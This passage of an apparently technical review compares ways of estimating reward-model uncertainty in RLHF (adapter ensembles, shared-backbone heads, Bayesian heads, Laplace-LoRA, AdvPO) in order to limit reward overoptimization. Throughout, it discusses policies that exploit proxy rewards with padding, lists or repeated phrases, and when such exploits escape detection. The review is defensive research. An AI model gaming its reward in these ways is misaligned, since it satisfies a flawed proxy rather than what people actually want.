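A penalty can also act directly on the members' predictions, but this may make them less accurate. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tested a diversity penalty on pairs of language models at four sizes. The penalty more than doubled the spread between the two models' predictions, but each model became less accurate, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit from the added spread. Models trained from independent seeds still had more spread and lower loss than the penalized pairs.

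#### Training on the mean score

UP-RLHF's ranking loss depends only on the mean of the members' scores, which may matter as much as the diversity term. Every member's score therefore gets the same correction on a given pair, whether or not that member ranked the pair correctly. In a separately trained ensemble, a member gets a stronger correction when it ranks the pair wrongly.

Suppose two members both score the preferred answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, so the mean difference is 1 and the loss is 0.31. If one member instead scores it 6 points higher and the other 4 points lower, the mean difference and the loss are unchanged. The second pair disagrees far more, but the disagreement does not measure how uncertain the label is. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found this kind of artificial diversity in other neural networks, and found that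 jointly trained ensembles generally did worse than independently trained ones. Zhai and colleagues did not compare their joint loss with separate training, so its effect on reward models is unknown.

### Accuracy and calibration in UP-RLHF

Zhai and colleagues tested five-member ensembles on two tasks. For TL;DR summaries, the reward models had about 350 million parameters, and a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the training labels. For assistant answers, the reward models were based on Llama2-7B and were trained on human labels. Zhai and colleagues report accuracy on held-out pairs and calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

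| Reward model | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, TL;DR | One model, fully tuned | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| OPT, TL;DR | Five plain adapters | 0.697 | 0.480 |
| OPT, TL;DR | Five diversified adapters | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Llama2-7B, assistant | One model, fully tuned | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| Llama2-7B, assistant | Five plain adapters | 0.710 | 0.496 |
| Llama2-7B, assistant | Five diversified adapters | 0.720 | 0.485 |

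On TL;DR, neither the adapters nor the diversity term changed accuracy much. On the assistant task, the diversity term raised accuracy by one percentage point. Zhai and colleagues give no error ranges. If the test set had 2,500 pairs, each accuracy would have a sampling error of about 0.9 points.

The calibration figures are hard to interpret. By the usual definition, a model that was 99% confident in every judgment and right 70% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.29. Values near 0.5 probably result from how Zhai and colleagues define or scale their measure. They rescale each model's scores so that its largest score difference on the test set corresponds to 99% confidence, so one extreme pair determines the scale for all the others.

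Comparing an ensemble of adapters with a single fully tuned model changes both the number of members and how they are trained. Mühlematter and colleagues report results for single models and ensembles of both kinds, which separates the benefit of adapters from the benefit of combining members.

| Image dataset (members) | Fully tuned: one model | Fully tuned: ensemble | Adapters: one model | Adapters: ensemble |
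|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects (16) | 76.6% | 79.8% | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| HAM10000, skin lesions (16) | 84.1% | 85.8% | 83.2% | 88.0% |
| iNaturalist 2017, species (4) | 42.6% | 49.6% | 47.7% | 49.3% |

On CIFAR-100, one model with an adapter scored 3 points higher than one fully tuned model, and combining members added about 3 points in both cases. If reward models behave similarly, much of the rise from 0.685 to 0.710 could come from training fewer parameters. The accuracy of a single adapter would settle this, but Zhai and colleagues do not report it.

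Zhai and colleagues succeeded with adapters, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported failure. Both groups started from a supervised model that had not learned to predict rewards, but Zhai and colleagues trained 1.25% of Llama2-7B's parameters and did not need to tune the whole model first. Differences in adapter size, learning rate or data could explain the conflicting results, but neither group tested these explanations.

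### Disagreement during optimization

Zhai and colleagues trained one policy on the mean score of the plain adapters and another on the mean score of the diversified adapters. They tracked the standard deviation of the members' scores for each policy's answers.

With plain adapters, disagreement rose steeply as the KL divergence went from 0 to about 50. This made it hard to tell good answers from the overoptimized ones that appeared at a KL of roughly 50 to 100. With diversified adapters, disagreement rose gradually throughout, which made it a more useful warning. However, the two ensembles scored different answers, because each was tested on a policy trained on its own scores.

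Diversity alone did not prevent overoptimization. A policy trained on the mean of the diversified adapters still overoptimized significantly on TL;DR. Zhai and colleagues then used the reward

r̄ − β₂(u − ū),

where u is the standard deviation of the members' scores on the answer and ū is its average over all answers so far. Subtracting ū keeps the penalty from lowering every reward, and it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged at any given moment. With this penalty, disagreement stayed within a narrow range and the gold score no longer fell, in runs with four seeds. The policy's proxy score was lower than without the penalty, but its gold score was higher.

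This agrees with Coste and colleagues' finding that, for full ensembles under PPO, penalizing disagreement worked better than taking the mean. It also shows that, on at least some exploits, adapters disagree enough for a penalty to have an effect. But Zhai and colleagues did not report a policy trained with the same penalty on plain adapters, so it is unclear how much the nuclear-norm term contributed to the final result.

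The complete method also gave better gold scores than ordinary RLHF on both tasks, and on TL;DR it did so at a lower KL divergence. Ordinary RLHF used a single fully tuned reward model, and none of the comparisons included a full ensemble. The results therefore support penalized adapters over one reward model, but they don't show how close the adapters come to five complete models. On the assistant task, the gold reward model had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the 7 billion in each ensemble member it was used to evaluate. Zhai and colleagues chose it because it was trained on more data.

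#### A test by another group

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) had much less success with adapters in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. During PPO, they penalized disagreement among five rank-32 adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They tried both ordinary adapters with different seeds and the UP-RLHF version, and kept whichever did better on each dataset. They compared the resulting policy with one trained by their own method, AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from a single reward model.

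| AdvPO's opponent | Assistant answers: AdvPO wins / loses | TL;DR: AdvPO wins / loses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one 7-billion-parameter reward model | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| Three fully tuned 3-billion-parameter models | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| Five adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model | 65.5% / 19% | 84% / 16% |

The adapters lost by the widest margin on both datasets, which suggests that they did worse than plain PPO with one reward model. This evidence is indirect because the adapter policy was never compared directly with the other two baselines. The comparisons used only 200 assistant prompts and 100 TL;DR posts, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Still, the margin on assistant answers is too large to be chance, so it shows at least that an adapter ensemble can fail badly in a new implementation. One possible reason is that the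 adapters started from a model that had not been trained to predict rewards, a problem that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had solved with full tuning.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues also object that the compute PPO needs to query every adapter for every sample can easily become a serious bottleneck.

### Other ways to make adapters differ

Adapters may not always be more alike than fully tuned models. On the skin-lesion images, Mühlematter and colleagues found that adapter members disagreed more often than fully tuned ones. The disagreement was useful, since combining members raised accuracy by 4.8 points for adapters and 1.7 for fully tuned models. On the iNaturalist species, however, the gains were 1.6 points for adapters and 7.0 for fully tuned models. On their one language task, classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, the ensemble of fully tuned models was slightly more accurate.

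The training recipe may explain part of this variation. *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of crop image segmentation, found that adapter ensembles were consistently less diverse than ensembles of full models under the simplest training settings. Randomly altering the training images made both kinds of ensemble more diverse and left the adapters almost as diverse as the full models.

Altering text in a comparable way is harder, but a developer can give each member different preference data. Menet and colleagues did this for ensembles of policies by giving every answer a random weight for each member, which was zero about 37% of the time. When they reduced this variation, so that the members relied more on their random A matrices to differ, the policies became less diverse. Raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 256 made the policies more diverse. Mühlematter and colleagues recommend keeping the rank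 low because high ranks can worsen calibration. The best rank therefore probably depends on what the ensemble is for.

Menet and colleagues also checked whether disagreement among members tracked error. In three molecular design tasks, the members' variance correlated with the squared error at 0.47 to 0.50, close to the 0.58 they derive as the limit for perfectly calibrated, normally distributed errors. This is encouraging, but their policies kept receiving true scores for their new answers. A reward model for RLHF usually learns from a fixed set of preference pairs and gets no such corrections while the policy exploits it.

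*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains each adapter on a separate part of the preference data. Its ensemble also consists of policies, which it combines cautiously at every word the model writes. *RewardUQ* (2026) benchmarks uncertainty estimates for reward models, including those from adapter ensembles.

None of these methods changes the backbone, which may be the most useful thing to vary. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* combined 261 adapted models that predict brain activity. Models with a different backbone or a different kind of output layer made errors that were substantially less correlated with the other models' errors. A developer could put a few adapters on each of two or three pretrained models, but would have to store every backbone.

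## Several reward heads on one shared model

An adapter ensemble still needs a separate pass through the backbone for each member. When the members are only reward heads, one pass supplies the features for all of them. This takes less compute than any other ensemble, but the members also share more of the model, so they can easily make the same errors.

### One pass, several scores

For a prompt x and an answer y, the backbone computes a feature vector z = h(x, y) with d entries. Head i is a list of d weights, wᵢ, and its score is

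rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢᵀz, for i = 1, …, k.

OPT-1.3B, a Meta language model with 1.3 billion parameters, has 2,048 features, so three linear heads add 6,144 weights. At two bytes per parameter, three separate copies of the model take up about 7.8 gigabytes, while one copy with three heads takes up about 2.6.

Averaging the scores of several linear heads is equivalent to using a single linear head. The mean score is (1/k) Σ wᵢᵀz = w̄ᵀz, where w̄ is the average of the heads' weights. Weight averaging and prediction averaging therefore agree exactly here, whereas they agree only approximately for complete reward models. Keeping several linear heads can help only if the combining rule uses their disagreement, as the minimum and the variance penalty do. This may be one reason Zhang, Chen and colleagues saw smaller best-of-n gains from linear heads than from adapters.

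Some reward models use several heads to score different objectives. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a study of models that ask research questions, puts one head per objective on a frozen language model. A reward model for an assistant could have one head for helpfulness and another for length. We should expect these heads to disagree, because a long, helpful answer can correctly score high on one and low on the other. In an ensemble, all the heads predict the same preferences, so if two heads on a common scale disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong.

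### What the heads' disagreement can detect

Head i's score differs from the mean score by (wᵢ − w̄)ᵀz. Squaring this and averaging over the heads gives the variance of the scores:

variance = zᵀCz, with C = (1/k) Σ (wᵢ − w̄)(wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ.

The matrix C is the covariance of the heads' weights and is the same for every answer. The answer affects the variance only through its features, so if two answers have the same features, each head scores them equally and the heads disagree by the same amount on both. If the backbone produces identical features for a real citation and an invented one, adding more heads cannot separate them.

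Errors in the features also affect every head. If the features are off by ε, head i's score is off by wᵢᵀε. All the heads share the part w̄ᵀε, so only the remainder, (wᵢ − w̄)ᵀε, can show up as disagreement.

A small number of heads can also miss errors that additional heads would catch. The k deviations wᵢ − w̄ sum to zero, so C has rank at most k − 1. Three heads on 2,048 features can therefore disagree along at most two directions, and changes along the other 2,046 leave the variance unchanged. A policy can raise its score along those directions without increasing the heads' disagreement.

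Suppose three features measure how fully an answer covers the question, how much it uses lists, and how much padding it has. All three heads give coverage a weight of 1 and padding a weight of 0.6, but their weights for lists are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Answer | Coverage, lists, padding | Heads' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and plain | 2, 0, 0 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
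| Incomplete, with lists | 1, 2, 0 | 1.4, 2.0, 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| Incomplete and padded | 1, 0, 3 | 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |

Taking the minimum of the three heads' scores correctly marks down the answer with lists, because the heads score lists differently. The padded answer still ranks highest, because all three heads overrate it equally.

The formula can also give an ordinary answer a large variance because the prompt is unusual. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves each head's per-prompt offset undetermined, and for linear heads this offset comes from features that depend only on the prompt. Comparing answers A and B to the same prompt by (z_A − z_B)ᵀC(z_A − z_B) removes this effect. Taking the minimum across heads still requires centred scores, a step *RewardUQ* describes as crucial and often overlooked.

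### Why heads trained on the same data converge

Suppose first that the backbone is frozen. Let Δ = z⁺ − z⁻ be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer in a pair. With n pairs, the loss for a head with weights w is

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(wᵀΔ).

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to feature differences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the connection back to a paper from 1988. The matrix of second derivatives is

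H = (1/n) Σ p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, with p = σ(wᵀΔ).

The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss is convex and has no separate valleys where different heads could settle. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² makes the loss strongly convex, so it has exactly one minimum. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves the corresponding result for models that fit a separate score to each item. Heads trained on the same pairs with this penalty all approach the same weights, whatever their initial weights.

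An example with a single feature shows the convergence. The two answers in every pair differ by 1 on this feature, and labelers prefer the answer with more of it in 75% of pairs. The best weight satisfies σ(w) = 0.75, so w = log 3 ≈ 1.10. The table shows three heads trained by gradient descent with a step size of 1 and no penalty.

| Training steps | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
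| 5 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

If a second feature never differs within a training pair, its gradient without the penalty on ‖w‖² is always zero, so the heads keep their starting weights of −1, 0 and 2 for it. If the policy later writes answers that vary in this feature, the heads will disagree about them, which is what a developer would want. The penalty removes this disagreement by pulling all three weights to zero, even though the training data contain no evidence about the feature.

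Most features fall between these extremes. Along a direction where the loss has curvature h, each step with learning rate η multiplies the difference between two heads by about 1 − ηh. After 500 steps, 0.7% of the initial difference is left if ηh = 0.01, but 95% is left if ηh = 0.0001.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied this setting, a linear reward on fixed features, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. With d features and n comparisons, they bound the error in the fitted weights by a multiple of √((d + log(1/δ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. But the bound measures error only along directions in which the paired answers differ. Errors in other directions can lead a policy that picks the highest-scoring answers to choose bad ones. Zhu and colleagues construct cases where such a policy stays at least 0.1 below the best possible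 reward on average, however many comparisons the reward model is trained on. A policy that lowers the scores of answers the data cover poorly does approach the best possible reward as data accumulate, provided that the data cover the best policy's answers well enough.

### Keeping the heads apart

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, while the heads still differ in directions where there is little data. But the stopping point also determines how well each head fits the data.

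Training each head on different data can keep their predictions different however long training lasts. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, put five heads on one Llama 3 model and assigned each training example to a random head, so each head learned from about a fifth of the data. For linear heads on fixed features, this gives each head about five times the sampling variance of a head trained on all the data, and averaging the five reduces the variance to roughly that of the single head. Splitting the data therefore increases disagreement between heads but doesn't improve their mean prediction.

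The heads can also be nonlinear, with a small neural network between the features and the score. This makes the loss non-convex, so heads with different starting weights can reach different solutions. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari et al., 2024) used ten such heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on a frozen Gemini Nano, a small Google language model.

They also penalized each head for moving away from its own random start. In the form that *RewardUQ* gives, the penalty for head i is

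(λ/m)‖θᵢ − θᵢ⁰‖²,

where θᵢ is the list of the head's m parameters and θᵢ⁰ is their starting value. For linear heads, its effect follows from a quadratic approximation to the loss. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖wᵢ − wᵢ⁰‖², the final difference between two heads along a direction with curvature h is λ/(h + λ) times their initial difference. With λ = 0.01, the heads keep 1% of the difference where h = 0.99, half of it where h = 0.01, and all of it where the data contain no information. The ordinary penalty pulls every head to zero in that last case. The random-start penalty also has this effect however long training lasts, which early stopping does not.

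The developer has to choose the penalty weight λ and the scale of the random starting weights, and both affect how much the heads appear to disagree. The penalty doesn't always help. In *RewardUQ*'s hyperparameter search, the best λ was zero for some base models.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model 100 extra heads. Each head's score is the sum of the outputs of two networks, one trained and one fixed at its random starting weights. Training can cancel the random network's output on answers like those in the data, but on unfamiliar answers that output may remain and make the heads disagree.

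Some evidence suggests that disagreement between heads like these is useful. Dwaracherla and colleagues used it to decide which answers a simulated labeler should compare. Their best method picked two answers, each ranked highest by a different head. It matched the quality that random pairs reached with 30,000 comparisons while using about a tenth as many, and it beat the best method that used a single score. The final policy was best-of-100 sampling, which is a mild form of optimization. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the random-start penalty from that of the nonlinear heads.

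### Training the backbone along with the heads

Dwaracherla and colleagues acknowledge that training only the heads limits performance. A frozen backbone may lack features that the heads need, and *RewardUQ* found that heads on frozen features did better when the backbone had already been tuned as a reward model. Developers usually train the backbone too. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's reward model was trained this way, and say they fixed the features in their own analysis only to simplify the theory.

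Once the features can change, the loss is no longer convex, because the score multiplies weights and features that both move during training. The heads no longer have to approach the same weights, but they can still learn the same errors. If training minimizes the heads' average loss, each step pushes the preferred answer's features in the direction

(1/k) Σ (1 − pᵢ)wᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that head i gives to the labeled preference. Early in training, every pᵢ is near one half, so the push is along the average head.

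Suppose three heads have orthogonal weight vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃, each with norm 1, and the backbone learns to detect an answer's length, s. If the backbone adds s(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) to the features, every head's score rises by exactly s. The weight vectors remain orthogonal, but all three heads reward length equally.

Asghari and colleagues trained the backbone through one main head. The 100 extra heads learned from the backbone's features without changing them, so they still inherit any error that training the main head introduced into the backbone.

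### Three heads against three reward models

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that heads can replace a full ensemble. They compared PPO using a single reward model, three separate reward models, and one reward model with three linear heads. They fine-tuned the backbone along with the heads and used the lowest of the three heads' scores as the reward.

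The policy and reward models were versions of OPT-1.3B, and the gold reward model was a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. The data came from AlpacaFarm, which sets aside 10,000 instructions for preference pairs. A quarter of the labels were wrong. Ahmed and colleagues ran PPO for 15 epochs to test overoptimization thoroughly and averaged the results over three seeds. Their list of settings gives 4 PPO epochs, but this may be the number of times PPO reuses each batch of answers.

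With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, a clear sign of overoptimization. Ahmed and colleagues report that the three heads reduced this decline and reached gold scores similar to those of the full ensemble.

It is harder to judge how closely the two methods match, because Ahmed and colleagues present the results only as graphs, with no table of final scores or of their variation between seeds. The reward scales differ, so one graph compares the heads with the single reward model and another compares them with the full ensemble. With three seeds per method, a difference smaller than about 1.6 times the seed-to-seed standard deviation could easily be chance. The gold model also comes from the same family as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors, and its scores may not show the resulting overoptimization.

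#### One epoch against three

The methods also had different amounts of training. Each of the three members of the full ensemble trained for three epochs, making nine passes over the preference data in total, while the model with three heads trained for one epoch.

When Ahmed and colleagues trained the separate reward models for only one epoch, the same as the heads, the full ensemble no longer prevented overoptimization. The heads therefore did better at equal training per model, and they probably didn't succeed just because models memorize fewer wrong labels in a shorter run. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the multi-head approach works better with features that the data leave underspecified, but they don't test this.

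Short training may be important for keeping the heads different from one another. One epoch over 10,000 pairs, at the listed batch size of 64, is about 156 updates. If Ahmed and colleagues used Adam at the listed learning rate of 0.00001, each head weight could move by only about 0.0016, whereas the usual random starting weights for a layer of this width have a typical size of 0.013. The heads would then have stayed close to their starting values, and nearly all the learning would have happened in the backbone. They don't report the heads' gold scores after three epochs, so it is unclear whether longer training would make the heads agree too much.

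#### Calibration and the doubts about shared backbones

Ahmed and colleagues also checked whether the heads' predicted probabilities matched how often the predictions were right. They found that the minimum was underconfident, since its confident predictions were right more often than the probabilities implied. They interpret this as helpful regularization.

Any heads that disagree would show much the same pattern. Suppose the heads give a preference probabilities of 95%, 90% and 80%, and their mean of 88% is well calibrated. The minimum is 80%, but the prediction is right 88% of the time. The result confirms that the minimum is conservative, but not that the heads disagree most about the answers they score wrongly, which protection against overoptimization requires.

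Gleave and Irving trained a complete copy of one pretrained model for each ensemble member, and found that disagreement between members only weakly tracked error. Ahmed and colleagues mistakenly describe that ensemble as linear heads on a shared backbone. They suggest that the result was poor because it concerned summarization, while AlpacaFarm has more open-ended questions. Because Gleave and Irving's members shared less than Ahmed's heads do, the weak correlation is more worrying for heads than Ahmed and colleagues suggest.

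The task-based explanation is also uncertain. Elsewhere, Ahmed and colleagues say that the Alpaca data emphasize closed questions with a well-defined answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system. They could have tested the explanation by measuring the correlation between the heads' disagreement and their error on both kinds of task. Their PPO result shows that the heads can help on AlpacaFarm even if that correlation is modest.

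### How many heads, and how to combine them

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that three heads may be optimal, and that more could add noise rather than useful diversity. They chose three because earlier work on full ensembles had found no gain from a fourth or fifth member. Extra heads need little compute, so there is less reason to stop at three, and each one can reveal disagreement in another direction. For ensembles of policies that share a backbone, Menet and colleagues found that performance improved up to about eight members.

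Taking the minimum of the heads' scores, however, also makes the reward more pessimistic as heads are added. If the scores on an answer are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the expected minimum is 0.85s below the mean for three heads, 1.16s for five and 2.51s for 100. According to Hahami and colleagues, the minimum can do worse than the mean when ensemble members are few or correlated, because it discards every score except the lowest. Heads are likely to be correlated, so a large set may work better with a variance penalty, whose strength the developer can set separately from the number of heads.

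Yan and colleagues tested a compromise between caution and performance. They first trained an ordinary reward model with one head, then trained five heads that each predict a mean score and a standard deviation. They trained the five heads with a squared-error loss, which puts them on a common scale. The reward is a weighted combination of the lowest score and the score from the head with the smallest predicted standard deviation.

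After 800 steps of PPO, giving the more confident head a weight of 0.4 raised average benchmark accuracy by 2.4% compared with using that head's score alone, and a weight of 0.6 raised it by 2.0%. Using the minimum of the heads' scores also beat using the maximum on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The mean fell between them and tended to lead to worse performance late in training. These results support using the heads' disagreement, but the benchmarks mostly test abilities such as arithmetic and general knowledge, not how well the answers match human preferences. Yan and colleagues also didn't compare the heads with a full ensemble.

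More recent work uses disagreement among heads to choose which answers to label. Taking the minimum reward across heads steers a policy away from uncertain answers, whereas Asghari and colleagues collected labels on them so that the reward model could correct its errors. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and asked a simulated labeler to compare the two on which the heads disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched one from ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Part of that gain came from updating the policy and reward model continuously as labels arrived. The team prevented a late collapse in the policy's performance by adding a small positive constant to each training signal, without penalizing disagreement, so the results don't show whether 100 heads would limit overoptimization without new labels.

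## Uncertainty estimates from cheap ensembles and single models

An ensemble of reward models can help a policy by providing a mean score that is steadier than any one member's. Disagreement among the members can also warn that a score may be unreliable. Adapters and nonlinear heads can provide both benefits, but weight averaging provides only the steadier score and multiple linear heads provide only the warning.

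Averaging reward scores to make them steadier has some theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close to the gold reward on the starting model's answers, the gains from optimizing the proxy carry over to the gold reward. It applies this result to the average of several training runs to explain why ensembles reduce overoptimization. But averaging removes only the errors that vary between runs.

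*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit in practice. A language model learned to solve school mathematics problems, and its reward was the average of four models' judgments. Three of the four were frozen and came from different developers. The average was smoother than a single model's judgment, but with longer training it kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions fell.

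### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and takes the average gap:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total.

A calibrated reward model can still be wrong about every answer that a policy exploits. Suppose a model is 80% confident on each of 1,000 test pairs. It wrongly prefers a padded answer in 100 of them and is right on 800 of the other 900, so its accuracy is 80% and its calibration error is zero. A policy trained against this model will learn to write padded answers, on which the model is 80% confident and always wrong. If all five members of an ensemble made this mistake, they would agree, so measuring their disagreement would not reveal it.

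Good calibration also doesn't show that disagreement is informative. A prediction of 50% can mean that people are evenly split or that the model has too little data to tell. Five members that all predict 50% have the same average as five that predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so the calibration error of the average is the same, but only the second group's disagreement indicates a lack of knowledge. In Gleave and Irving's ensembles, the average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement only weakly tracked error.

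### The RewardUQ benchmark

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, is the broadest comparison of these uncertainty estimates so far. It tests four methods:

- eight LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head
- 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen backbone
- dropout, which scores each answer 20 times with a different random set of features switched off before the last layer of a DPO-trained model
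- one Bayesian linear head on a frozen backbone, which estimates uncertainty from the training data

The training data came from three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). The evaluation used RewardBench. Some reward models started from Qwen 3, a family of general language models, and others from Skywork reward models, which are Qwen 3 models already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs.

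Each method gives an answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which form an interval r ± βu. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes:

score = C / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − F / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

Here a is the accuracy, C is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and F is the share on which it is confident and wrong. If the accuracy is 80%, C is 50% and F is 5%, the score is 0.46. Narrower intervals that raised C to 70% and F to 15% would lower the score to 0.42.

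The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings, but the small neural-network heads did better after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model made more difference than the choice of method. Both frozen-backbone methods gained most from starting with a Skywork reward model, whose features already suited the task. The adapters and dropout did better than the frozen-backbone methods when all started from generic Qwen 3 models, because they could change the features during training. Most earlier studies started from generic models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that many of them could have had better results by starting from a reward model.

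The four methods had similar calibration errors, below 0.1 on the two models the paper examines most closely. The errors were similar partly because the selection procedure capped calibration error when choosing each method's settings. The benchmark also measures whether the intervals contain the observed frequencies, but an interval from 0% to 100% would always pass that test.

The ranking may also depend on the multiplier β, which was 2 for the neural-network heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A different β would change which predictions count as confident.

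The benchmark has two larger gaps as a test of substitutes. It includes no full ensemble, so it can't show how much of the warning the substitutes lose. It also trains no policy, a deliberate choice to study the estimates in isolation. The estimates are therefore tested on RewardBench's fixed set of answers, rather than on answers a policy learned to produce because these reward models overrate them.

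### One Bayesian linear head

The Bayesian linear head needs no members. It starts from the best-fitting weights and asks how far they could move before the fit to the training data became noticeably worse. If the data constrain a direction tightly, the weight in that direction is well known. The Laplace approximation turns this idea into a normal distribution centred on the best weights, with covariance H⁻¹. The matrix H is the curvature of the training loss:

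H = Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over training pairs, p is again the predicted probability of the labelled preference, and λ comes from the assumption that weights are probably small. The uncertainty of an answer with features z is then

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Unlike the disagreement among a few linear heads, this estimate covers every direction.

A small example shows what this estimate can detect. It uses λ = 1 and leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which *RewardUQ* also omits to save computation. The two responses in each training pair differ by one unit in a single feature.

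| Feature | Training pairs that differ in it | Entry in H | Uncertainty from one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 99 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Length, which labelers wrongly favour | 99 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Use of emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the policy starts filling its answers with emoji, the uncertainty rises sharply. If it writes longer and longer answers, the uncertainty per unit of length is no higher than per unit of completeness, because the data contain many comparisons between answers of different lengths. The estimate measures only how much evidence the data provide, so misleading evidence lowers the uncertainty as much as correct evidence does.

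Leaving out p(1 − p) also makes the head's uncertainty estimates too low. Because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the full formula would give at least twice the uncertainty in well-covered directions. A larger β can correct this fully only if the estimates are too low by the same factor in every direction.

A developer can add this kind of uncertainty estimate to a reward model that has already finished training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does so with a head of about 512 parameters and uses the estimate to choose which answers people should compare.

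### Laplace-LoRA

A Bayesian head treats the features as fixed and correct. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the Laplace approximation to the weights of a LoRA adapter, so the estimate also covers uncertainty about how the adapter changes the features. The variance of an answer's score is gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights and Σ is the approximate covariance of those weights. The paper subtracts a multiple of this variance, or of its square root, from the score.

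Their proxy was a 70-million-parameter model trained on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They give an example of an answer that a warning should catch, in which a heavily overoptimized policy keeps repeating phrases such as "ensure quality". The proxy scored it 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9.

The main test was best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. When the ordinary reward model chose the answers, their gold score fell at large n. The Laplace penalty reduced this overoptimization considerably. The variance and standard-deviation penalties performed about equally well.

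Yang and colleagues compared a single Laplace-LoRA model only with a single ordinary model, not with an ensemble. Plain ensembles did much better than the single ordinary model, and ensembles whose members each had a Laplace penalty did better still. Their results therefore support adding the method to an ensemble more than replacing the ensemble with it. They also mention gains in reinforcement learning but present no results for it.

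The combined penalty adds up each member's own variance and divides by the square of the number of members, which assumes that their errors are independent. If the errors are positively correlated, the penalty will understate the uncertainty of the mean. It is also unusual in that it doesn't use disagreement between members.

### AdvPO's worst-case reward

AdvPO, the method that Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested against adapter ensembles, takes its uncertainty from the last layer of an ordinary reward model:

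u = b√(zᵀM⁻¹z), with M = λI + Σ zzᵀ.

The sum includes every answer in the preference data, preferred or rejected. For a model with 4,096 features, M has 16.8 million entries, and the developer computes its inverse once before PPO begins. The formula comes from a bound for infinitely wide networks, and in practice the researchers tune the constant b.

M adds up the features of individual answers, while the Bayesian head's H adds up the feature differences within each pair. If the two answers in every training pair were equally polite, the labels would contain no information about the value of politeness. Uncertainty about that value would correctly be high under H but too low under M.

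#### One wrong reward for all answers

The simplest use of u is to subtract it from each answer's score. AdvPO instead looks for the single set of head weights, among all those plausible given the data, that makes the policy look worst on average compared with a set of reference answers. The policy then trains against that pessimistic reward. The resulting penalty is

b√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where g is the average feature vector of the policy's answers minus that of the reference answers.

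Suppose the reward model's weight on formality is uncertain. Half the policy's answers are one unit more formal than the reference answers, and half are one unit less formal. Penalizing each answer separately, by 1 per unit in either direction, lowers the average reward by 1. AdvPO's penalty is zero, because any single wrong weight that overrates the formal answers underrates the informal ones by the same amount. If every answer is instead one unit more formal, both methods subtract 1. Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that AdvPO is never more pessimistic on average than the answer-by-answer penalty.

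#### Results against ensembles

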